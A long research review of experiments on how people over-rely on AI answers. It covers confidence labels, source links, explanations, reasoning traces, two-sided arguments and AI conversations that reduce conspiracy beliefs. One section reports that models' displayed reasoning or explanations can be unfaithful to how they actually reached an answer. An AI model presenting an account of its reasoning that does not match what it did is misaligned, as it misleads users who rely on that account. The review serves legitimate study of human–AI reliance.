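### What "85% confident" means to readers

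Warren and colleagues first interviewed eight chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, to find out how people understand confidence labels. The participants saw mock-ups of a medical conversation with labels such as "85%" or "high confidence". All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the labels meant.

Some participants thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had double-checked its work. Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

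An accurate confidence label can still cause over-reliance if people misunderstand it. Someone who reads "85%" as the chance that the answer is right should expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong, and may decide to check an important one. Someone who thinks it means the AI has already verified the answer has no reason to check.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem, or the dose of a blood pressure drug, none of which is a misinformation topic. The answer was correct in half of the conditions and incorrect in the other half, such as advice to water the plant every day. It appeared with no indicator, a confidence label in one of three formats, source icons, or source icons with a sentence about how far the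 sources agreed. Both correct and incorrect answers could appear with high or low confidence.

People could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 and incorrect ones at 3.63. Confidence labels changed their ratings about as much, though the labels had nothing to do with accuracy. Among people who saw some indication of confidence, answers marked as high confidence were rated 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62.

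The effects of the label and of accuracy appeared to add together, which allows a rough estimate of their combined effect. A correct answer labelled high confidence would score about 3.85, and an incorrect answer labelled low confidence about 3.54. If the labels were swapped, both answers would score about 3.7, and people would no longer favour the correct one. This fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people separate right answers from wrong ones better when an AI's wording matches its internal confidence.

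The format of the indicator had little effect on trust. Before participants learned the right answer, they trusted the chatbot slightly more with a verbal confidence label or source icons than with a percentage. None of the indicators significantly changed trust compared with showing no indicator. Most of the interviewees had preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but percentages received the lowest trust ratings in the experiment.

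After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, which depended overwhelmingly on whether the chatbot had been correct. Warren and colleagues say this suggests that indicators may have limited practical impact. But outside an experiment, readers usually aren't told the right answer soon afterward and may act on their first impression, so the small effects measured before the answer was revealed are more relevant.

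Learning the right answer changed trust much more when the chatbot had been wrong. Among people who had seen an indication of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after an incorrect one. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence label and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Interviewees had said that a confident mistake would put them off the system, and the researchers suggest that cautious labels may be safer. The fall after high-confidence labels may be larger partly because people who saw them started with more trust.

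People most wanted confidence labels on medical answers, but the labels did not solve the problem of telling correct medical answers from incorrect ones. In the survey, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. In the experiment, participants rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others, whether the answer gave the correct starting dose of a drug or one five times as high. Participants who saw a confidence indicator were not significantly better at telling right from wrong on the medical question than on the other two.

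## Evidence shown beside the AI's verdict

A link helps only the readers who open it. Some systems therefore show the passages the AI used to reach its verdict in the same window as the answer. But most answers also come with an explanation, and a reader who finds it convincing has less reason to look at the passages.

### ChatGPT's explanations against Wikipedia passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, directly compared explanations with passages. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool each other with statements based on Wikipedia, so they were closer to hard trivia than to rumours. One claim was that Neptune has more than 13 moons and has been visited by only one spacecraft.

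Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia passages found by a search tool, or a short explanation from ChatGPT based on the same passages. The ChatGPT model was GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date, and its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

People judged 73% of claims correctly with passages and 74% with explanations, compared with 59% with no help. Explanations were quicker, taking one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But accuracy was similar only because ChatGPT was usually right, as the table shows.

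| What people saw | Correct judgements when ChatGPT was right | Correct judgements when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. At these rates, people judge more claims correctly with explanations than with passages only if the AI is right about more than 70% of claims.

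The last two rows show the researchers' attempts to reduce over-reliance. For the two-sided explanation, ChatGPT argued once that the claim was true and once that it was false, and people saw both arguments side by side. They did 21 points better than with the ordinary explanation when that explanation was wrong, but 14 points worse when it was right. Two-sided explanations would therefore help overall only with an AI that is wrong about more than 40% of claims.

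Readers of two-sided explanations had to decide which argument was better, and ChatGPT could make a false one sound convincing. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third of all time in wins. ChatGPT's argument for it stated that he ranked third, although he ranked fifth. In other cases ChatGPT failed to argue its assigned side, so both explanations reached the same answer. People mentioned this in about 27% of the reasons they gave. They would lose that clue if a model argued both sides well, which matters for later tests of two-sided explanations on science questions.

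The other remedy was to show the passages together with the ordinary explanation. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw both judged 43% of claims correctly, compared with 35% for people who saw only the explanation. According to the paper's introduction, both remedies significantly reduced over-reliance, but this 8-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). With only 16 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. People spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the passages, and many still agreed with the wrong explanation.

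When people who saw no passages rejected a wrong explanation, their most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. Its explanation then gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and the location of his grave as the Bronx.

### Sources and contradictions in a larger experiment

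Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources separately in their experiment with the fictional model Theta. Each participant saw eight replies, half of them wrong. Each reply came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

| Theta's reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
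| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People accepted wrong answers shown alone more often than right answers shown alone because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Comparing the rows is more informative. Links, unlike explanations, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links reversed most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

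Adding an explanation to the links raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong, so people would make more correct judgements with both than with links alone if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. The links in this experiment were real and mostly led to accurate pages, so the results don't support using invented links like those that have raised trust elsewhere.

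Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with such contradictions, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The comparison depends on only three questions, which people may have found easier to doubt for other reasons.

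Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find contradictions and highlight them for readers. That would help with careless errors, but an explanation can be consistent and still be wrong.

### How few people open the links

Of Theta's 308 users, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one in every reply that had links. Overall, users opened a link in 26% of the replies that had them.

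When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer more often (37% of the time) than people who left the links alone (24%) or were shown none (about 20%). People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. Of those who opened a link, 63% still accepted the wrong answer, even though the pages were mostly accurate.

People ignore links just as much in other settings. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References (2026)* found that people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot it covered. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Users were satisfied with the answers regardless. In March 2025, Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults and found that they very rarely clicked the sources in Google's AI summaries (The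 Decoder, *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*).

Here too, people report clicking links more often than browsing data suggests they do. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links, and another 37% said they sometimes did. Press Gazette reports a later figure of 42% for "always or often" among people who use chatbots for news. These surveys and the browsing data cover different people and products, but the gap is so wide that self-reports are probably a poor guide to how often anyone checks.

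*The Decision to Verify (2026)* cites a finding that almost 90% of the statements in information-seeking conversations contain something worth checking. Readers cannot check everything, so they have to choose which answers to check, and they have little reason to choose a wrong answer that is fluent.

### The windmill claim with its evidence attached

In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, which included the windmill claim, participants could read evidence without following a link. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, each with a language model's verdict, a certainty score and two buttons that opened short passages of evidence. They imagined that their job was to publish assessments of claims, and for each claim they chose either "use AI prediction" or "do more research".

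The AI judged the windmill claim "false" with 31% certainty. One group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and certainty score. A second group read an explanation of the verdict, which quoted the evidence against the claim. A third group read an explanation of the certainty score, which listed phrases in the evidence that agreed or disagreed with the claim.

According to one passage, a professor did not say that a windmill would "never generate" the energy invested in it. The explanation of the score quoted those words without the denial and presented them as support for the claim. Anyone who opened the passage could see the mistake, and some participants in this group complained that the explanations were contradictory.

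The score was also easy to misread. The instructions described it as the AI's confidence in its verdict, but the researchers calculated it from how evenly the model spread its probabilities over three options: true, false and not enough information. The most likely of three options must have a probability of at least a third, so 31% cannot have been the model's probability that "false" was right. People followed 63% of the verdicts with high scores and 47% of those with low scores, although half of the verdicts in each set were wrong.

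People accepted 73% of right verdicts and 36% of wrong ones overall, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to either rate. They accepted 39% of wrong verdicts with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the score and 36% with neither. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the study and adds a separate test of over-reliance, which also found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Average trust was similar across the groups, ranging from 32.0 to 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50. However, people found both kinds of explanation more helpful than the bare restatement.

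Participants opened the evidence far more often than people usually open links. Sixty-four per cent opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. Among those without a real explanation, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one, so explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. The explanations also included long quotations from the passages, which may be why people who read less of the evidence did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts.

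Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen. But these answers are only approximate, since people whose explanation just repeated the verdict and score still said they had used it in 34% of their decisions.

### Low trust and checking the evidence

Trust in the AI correlated negatively with use of the evidence (−0.29) and positively with use of the explanations (0.26). Distrust may well lead people to check the evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But checking can also make people trust the AI less. Participants rated their trust after seeing all eight claims, and anyone who had read the evidence carefully would have found several mistakes by then. Another participant said that the AI seemed less trustworthy when its decision contradicted the evidence.

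Both correlations are weak, accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in what people used. But if distrust does lead people to check, showing evidence is a limited safeguard, because the people most likely to accept a wrong verdict are the least likely to read the passage that would correct it.

The reported figures for trust and agreement with the AI can't all be correct. The correlation between the two was positive overall (+0.425) but negative within each group (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). This can happen when groups have very different averages, but these groups had nearly the same averages on both measures.

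A positive relationship is more plausible. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of +0.57 between trust in an AI and acceptance of its answers in a different checking task. But a sign error would not fully explain the discrepancy, because with averages this close, groups with correlations of +0.17 to +0.35 could not combine to give a figure as high as 0.425.

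### Judging a source by its numbers

Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names to keep opinions of particular outlets from affecting the results, and they told participants to assume the evidence was reasonably reliable. Participants still wanted to know where it came from, and some said they found it hard to trust without a name. They looked for clues in the format and language of the passages and, most often, in whether they contained statistics.

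The claim "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics" shows how this could go wrong. The AI wrongly called it true with 73% certainty. One passage said that a single tea bag releases 11.6 billion microplastic particles into a cup, which sounds like solid research. But that passage came from a company advertising its own plastic-free tea bags, and it also said that not all tea bags contain plastic. The other passage came from another tea seller. Careful readers could notice the sales pitch because the company names were still in the text, but others might be impressed by the big number and accept the wrong verdict.

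Warren and colleagues do not report results for each claim, so it isn't clear how many people made this mistake. Removing outlets' names may prevent partisan reactions, but it also removes a quick way to spot a source with something to sell.

### Does visible evidence prevent over-reliance?

Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations do not necessarily lead to over-reliance when people have access to evidence. People in their experiment accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show whether the evidence lowered that rate.

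The experiment also does not rule out harm from explanations. People accepted wrong verdicts 4 percentage points more often with an explanation than without one. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about 9 points, so the true effect could range from a reduction of 5 points to an increase of 13. In the Theta experiment, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 points without links and 8.7 points with them. Both figures are well within that range, so the two studies' results are compatible.

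The 36% is not directly comparable with the much higher acceptance of Theta's wrong answers, because the choices were different. Theta's users had to answer yes or no, so rejecting its answer meant backing the opposite one. Participants in the windmill experiment could choose "do more research", which required only a doubt. Someone who chose it every time would never over-rely on the AI but would also learn nothing from it. Participants chose it for 27% of the right verdicts. They also answered a follow-up question about whether they thought the AI was wrong or just wanted more information, but the paper does not report how many gave each answer.

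The mistakes were also unusually easy to catch, because several passages came from fact-checkers' articles and included their conclusions. One of the windmill passages began "Factually Inaccurate". In another case, the AI wrongly rejected a claim that Lagan Valley is one of the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland, although the evidence included a statement that this was "fair to say". Users accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts, which is a worse result given that the correction was one click away. Evidence about a new rumour will rarely give the answer so plainly.

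The researchers also gave participants reason to be attentive. They paid them £4.50 for about half an hour, allowed up to five minutes per claim, and excluded 22 people based on attention and memory checks. An earlier version of the task had no time limit and asked whether each claim was true or false. In three trial sessions, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to make them consider its advice. Someone scrolling on a phone is more likely to read the AI's advice and ignore the evidence.

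Payment alone cannot explain why so many people opened the passages, though, because Theta's users were also paid and mostly ignored the links. Convenience probably mattered, as did explanations that referred to "Evidence 1" and "Evidence 2". Being watched may also matter. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people who used ChatGPT while thinking aloud to a researcher opened sources 64% of the time, far more than the online participants did.

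Irons and colleagues compared evidence with explanations more directly, although their material was not misinformation. They had 162 people check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw only an AI-written explanation.

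People accepted 71.5% of the details with the article, 64.7% with the paragraphs and 86.5% with the explanation. These figures and each group's overall accuracy imply the following approximate rates.

| What people saw | Right details accepted | Wrong details accepted | Seconds per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 33 |
| Explanation | 98% | 60% | 25 |

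Explanations also raised trust in the AI that had produced the details, to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among people shown the article and 4.3 among those shown the paragraphs. People with explanations missed more errors but accepted nearly all the correct details, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The paragraphs led people to reject more correct details, perhaps when the passages did not cover everything needed to confirm them.

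The design probably exaggerated the danger of explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct, but had instructed that AI to justify the answer. This gave participants more reason to trust the explanations than they would have had if they had known the AI's real instructions. The analysis also left out most cases in which people had not opened the material, so it measures how evidence affects people who look at it, who may be a small minority of those who see fact-checks on a phone.

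## Showing the model's reasoning

Many chatbots now explain their answers and also show a reasoning trace, the text a model produces before it answers. A trace for the windmill claim might start with the post treated as true, followed by doubts about the quotation, another reading and the verdict "false". Readers may hope to learn from the trace how the model reached its verdict and how close it came to a different one.

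### What users see

The model DeepSeek R1 shows its full reasoning trace. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show only what appears to be a summary of theirs, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). A chatbot can also write an explanation to justify an answer it has already reached.

Full traces are hard to read. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) report in *RETRACE* that a small version of R1 produces more than 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a typical mathematics question. They built software that divides a trace into labelled and summarised steps. The 18 people who tried it understood the model's approach better, and with less effort, than when they read the raw text. The test did not measure whether they could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

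None of these texts necessarily shows how the model reached its answer. Sun calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer, and plausible if people find it coherent. A text can be plausible without being faithful. Palod and colleagues cite studies in which models did not always follow their own traces, and in which having a correct trace was only loosely related to having a correct answer. A summary can also leave out doubts and mistakes, and an explanation written afterwards may even come from a different model. Readers are unlikely to notice when an explanation is unfaithful. In an experiment by Manasi Sharma and others, which Palod and colleagues also cite, people who saw one response at a time found unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as faithful ones.

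An unfaithful explanation can still be useful for checking a claim, because someone who wants to know whether the windmill post is true needs a sound argument more than a record of the model's computation. But a right verdict does not guarantee a sound argument. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compared models' reasoning about scientific claims with a human expert's. Even when the models had the full study and detailed instructions, GPT-5's reasoning matched the expert's for only 32% of claims, Qwen3-32B's for 16% and Claude Opus 4.7's for 8%. The mismatches are not all errors, since a model can reach the right verdict through different but valid reasoning, and newer models may do better.

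### False trust on hard science problems

Palod and colleagues tested all three kinds of text on high school graduates, using mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew the basics but mostly could not solve the questions, so they could not easily check the answers for themselves. Each person judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, were correct, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

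The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the full trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation that argued for the answer, or a two-sided explanation that argued for and against it.

The paper's main measure is "false trust", the share of the answers a person accepted that were wrong. Someone who accepts ten answers, four of them wrong, has a false trust rate of 40%. This rate can fall because people accept more right answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones. The share of all wrong answers that people accept is a more direct measure of over-reliance.

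| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

(The last column differs by up to about a point from what the acceptance rates imply, because the paper's tables are not fully consistent.)

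Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their figures, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. In a footnote, they suggest that these people knew too little science to judge an answer without an explanation. That may be true, but it implies that the explanations helped.

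The claim about traces isn't supported by the share of wrong answers people accepted either, which was 54% both with and without a trace. They accepted almost 15 points more of the right answers with a trace. Acceptance of wrong answers was higher only with the one-sided explanation, by about four points. The paper also says that only the two-sided explanation led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, but the summary did too, by smaller margins.

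These comparisons are uncertain because the groups were small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so chance could produce a gap of up to 14 points between two groups, or an even larger one because each person made several of the judgements. The differences in acceptance of wrong answers are all smaller than that, and the trace's gain on right answers is barely large enough to distinguish from chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that traces increase over-reliance, but it can't rule out an increase of several points.

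People judged 60% of answers correctly with either the full trace or the two-sided explanation, but this tie depended on half of the AI's answers being wrong. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people responded in the same way, they would judge 69% of answers correctly with the trace and 65% with the two-sided explanation. They would still accept fewer wrong answers with the two-sided explanation.

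Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time and the full traces only 56.5% of the time. The one-sided explanations gave people the strongest sense of understanding R1's process but had the weakest connection to it, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written them after R1 answered.

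When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. The paper's figures imply that 56% of answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, against 45% with helpful ones. A confusing trace was therefore a slight warning of a wrong answer, and people seem to have benefited from their doubts. A tidy summary could remove that warning, although the summary group in this experiment did not accept more wrong answers.

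### When the reader knows something the AI does not

A much larger experiment found that visible reasoning made people follow an AI more, even when they had better information. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. They studied ten past hiring decisions, then predicted whether new candidates should get the job. For each candidate, they first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned a small payment for each correct choice.

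For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had scores for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a score for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this score.

One group saw only the words "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. Another saw a brief line of reasoning, and a third saw a longer version in which three lines of reasoning all reached the same recommendation. The text came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and appeared word by word.

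| Reasoning shown | Agreement with AI, same information | Agreement with AI, person knew more | Accuracy gained from extra knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All groups followed the AI less once they knew more than it did, but the drop was smaller among people who saw its reasoning. This difference appeared even though participants had to decide alone first, which usually makes people more careful. Chen and colleagues call agreement with the AI "trust", although it measures reliance.

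Brief and long reasoning worked equally well. This surprised the researchers because studies of persuasion generally find that fuller arguments persuade more. Steyvers and colleagues had also found that people were more confident in answers with longer explanations. In the hiring task, having some reasoning may have mattered more than what it said. The two extra lines of reasoning also added little, since they supported the same recommendation and drew on the same incomplete information.

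Chen and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning makes people use their own knowledge less. The smaller accuracy gains among people who saw reasoning fit this conclusion but slightly exaggerate the harm. These gains are relative to accuracy on the first 20 candidates, when people who saw reasoning were already a little more accurate because following the AI was usually wise. Part of their smaller gain therefore reflects this higher starting point.

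Someone who witnessed the event in a disputed post, or who knows the town where a photograph was supposedly taken, is in a similar position to these hiring managers, but people who ask a chatbot about a rumour often lack such knowledge. The hiring task also followed an artificial formula, and nobody had a political reason to prefer one answer.

### Visible steps in fact-checking

No published experiment appears to have tested the traces of current reasoning models on rumours or false news, so conclusions about misinformation have to come from other tasks. The closest evidence comes from two experiments in which people checked facts with an AI that showed its intermediate steps.

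*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) asked 233 people to judge ten claims using passages from Wikipedia. An AI split each claim into three smaller ones, checked each against the passages and combined the results into a verdict. Seven of its ten verdicts were right. People judged each claim on their own before they saw the AI's verdict.

One group saw only the verdict, and another also saw the three smaller claims with the AI's answer to each. A third group checked the smaller claims themselves before seeing the AI's answers. A fourth did the same and also rated how useful each passage was. The paper gives accuracy for every claim, which is enough to calculate the acceptance rates.

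| Version | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 86% | 66% | 71% |
| Verdict with the AI's steps | 86% | 76% | 67% |
| Person checked each step first | 80% | 66% | 66% |
| Person also rated each passage | 74% | 68% | 62% |

Seeing the AI's steps did not change how often people accepted its correct verdicts, but it raised their acceptance of wrong ones by about ten points. One true claim included the fact that the travel company Orient Express was renamed Belmond in 2014. The AI got two of its three steps wrong and called the claim false. A third of the people who saw only the verdict still judged the claim correctly, compared with 15% of those who also saw the steps.

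People in this experiment accepted more mistakes even though the steps were a faithful outline of how the system reached its verdict. Palod and colleagues worry that traces mislead because they may not be faithful, but faithful traces can mislead too, because a wrong step can make a wrong verdict look better supported.

The evidence for harm is still limited, because the AI was wrong about only three claims. When people began with the right answer and then saw a wrong verdict, they kept their own answer an average of 73% of the time with the verdict alone and 47% of the time with the steps, a significant difference. The paper also reports a significant rise in overall agreement with the AI, from 80% to 83%, but its table of results shows no significant difference between the group that saw only the verdict and the group that saw the steps. Stated trust in the AI did not change significantly.

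When people checked each step first, the extra over-reliance disappeared, but they rejected more correct verdicts. Rating every passage added mental effort and lowered accuracy further. The AI used GPT-3.5 and another old model, so its mistakes may have been easier or harder to spot than a current chatbot's.

In the other experiment, people checked sentences that Gemini had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, gave its reasoning and reached a verdict. Ten groups, each of about 72 people, saw different parts of this output or none of it. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

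People with no help judged 71% of sentences correctly when the checker was right and about 62% when it was wrong. With the search results and quotations alone, these figures rose to 79% and 64%, although the second increase was not significant. With the reasoning and verdicts added, people judged 86% correctly when the checker was right but only about 45% when it was wrong. (The 45% follows from the overall accuracy of 69.8%.)

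At these rates, adding the reasoning and verdicts helps only if the AI is right more than about three-quarters of the time, which is close to the threshold in Si and colleagues' study.

When the checker was wrong, people did clearly worse if they saw a verdict with either the reasoning or a confidence score, so reasoning was not the only cause of the harm. People who saw only a verdict, or reasoning without a verdict, also did somewhat worse, but not significantly so. Reasoning may do the most harm when it leads to an explicit conclusion that people can adopt.

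These results come from people who were told to be critical and repeatedly warned that the checker could be wrong. In a later round, with more experienced people, the quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences. Adding the checker's verdicts and confidence to the quotations made people less accurate than they were with no help.

### Arguments for and against the answer

Two-sided explanations, which argue both for and against an answer, are meant to stop people from accepting it just because the case for it sounds good. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw both sides accepted right answers about seven percentage points more often, and wrong ones about seven points less often, than people who saw only the answer. Both differences could be due to chance, though Si and colleagues also found that contrasting arguments reduced over-reliance.

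Jain and colleagues found no benefit from a similar design. They showed people two complete fact-checks of the same sentence, one concluding that it was accurate and the other that it wasn't. These people's accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from the 67.3% among people with no help. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they did not gain from its right answers either. They had twice as much text to read as in the next-longest version and may have ignored it. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

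The two designs also gave people different information. Participants in the science experiment knew which answer the AI had given, so the case against that answer worked as a warning. Those who saw two opposing fact-checks had no overall verdict.

People may also need some knowledge of the subject to weigh two arguments. In the science experiment, two-sided explanations seemed to help most when people thought they might solve the problem given more time. With these explanations, they judged 64% of answers correctly, compared with 47% when they saw only the answer. When people said they could not solve the problem, they judged slightly more answers correctly with the full trace than with the two-sided explanation (59% against 57%), and the full trace also had a lower false trust rate. This contradicts the paper's statement that two-sided explanations were the most helpful format for this group,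 though the subgroups were too small to be conclusive.

### Trust in reasoning that people have not checked

People may judge reasoning by whether they agree with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 800 people in which an AI reasoned about moral situations that combined text and images. The researchers inserted omissions, contradictions or invented details into the reasoning. Participants often trusted flawed reasoning when they agreed with the outcome. A confident tone made them examine the reasoning less closely but barely changed their agreement or stated trust.

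A similar habit would be a problem in political fact-checking, where readers often want a particular verdict. However, moral questions have no agreed answer to check the outcome against. People may look harder at the reasoning when asked about a factual claim, at least when they have no stake in the result.

Visible thinking can raise ratings even when it contains no reasoning about the question. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people asked a chatbot for advice about a bad habit and a difficult feeling. Before the advice, one group saw a five-second panel of "thinking" in which the chatbot said it aimed to give expert guidance based on reliable knowledge. A second group saw a panel that promised empathy and support, and a third saw no thinking.

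The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice in every group, so the displayed thinking played no part in producing it. Even so, showing the expert version raised scores for "understanding and trust" from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. The score with the supportive version was 65.4, not significantly different from the score with no thinking shown. Ratings of the chatbot's competence did not differ significantly between the groups.

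Only one of the four statements behind the "understanding and trust" score was about trust. The other three were about whether the chatbot had understood the person's goals, needs and intentions, so the increase may largely reflect people feeling understood. The five-second wait may also have mattered, because only people who saw the chatbot's thinking had it. One of them came to "trust that it was taking its time to answer me seriously". A group that waited five seconds without any text would show how much of the effect came from the delay.

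The supportive thinking also led some people to expect warmer and more personal advice than they got, which disappointed them. A fact-checking chatbot that announces a careful review of the evidence could also disappoint readers, but only if they can tell the review was poor.

### Less trust but the same reliance

Reasoning displays usually present the route to an answer as a coherent whole, but *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) broke an AI's answers into separate claims and linked them to evidence in scientific papers. It also marked unsupported claims and listed the papers' relevant points that the answer had left out.

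The study's 26 participants were scientists and engineers at NASA. They edited two AI-written drafts about human missions to Mars, one combining the findings of four papers and the other defending one of those papers against likely criticism. While editing, they could ask a chatbot about the papers. Each person used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary chatbot that linked its sentences to the source text for the other.

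Trust in the AI averaged 3.68 on a seven-point scale with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary links. But people kept about as much of the AI's draft in both cases, averaging 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it on a scale where 1 means that the person changed nothing. Neither that difference nor the difference in people's confidence in the finished text was significant.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that people had too little time and energy to act on their doubts. They had about 20 minutes for each draft and had to learn a new interface, which they found harder to use than the ordinary one. They were unpaid volunteers, and the researchers excluded 12 of the 38 who finished, some because delays had kept them from using the system properly.

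The way the study measured reliance may also explain this result. PaperTrail analysed the chatbot's answers to questions, while the reliance score came from edits to a draft that the same AI model had written earlier. People who doubted the answers would not necessarily know what was wrong with the draft. The score also counted every sentence people kept as reliance, accurate or not. If most of a draft was sound, people were right to keep most of it, even if they trusted the AI less.

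## Conversations that correct conspiracy beliefs

People who say they distrust AI still become less sure of their conspiracy theory after arguing with an AI about it. This is a clearer case than PaperTrail of AI influencing people who don't trust it much. The cause could be the facts the AI gives, the conversation itself, or a special trust in machines.

### The 2024 experiments

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as a secret plot by powerful people. Corrections of such beliefs usually have small effects, and many psychologists concluded that believers have motives that evidence cannot affect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had rarely heard good answers to their specific reasons for believing.

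Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. An AI condensed each account into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, responding to the reasons the person had given. A comparison group talked to the AI about something unrelated. Afterwards, all participants rated their own sentence again.

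Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims they evaluated as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

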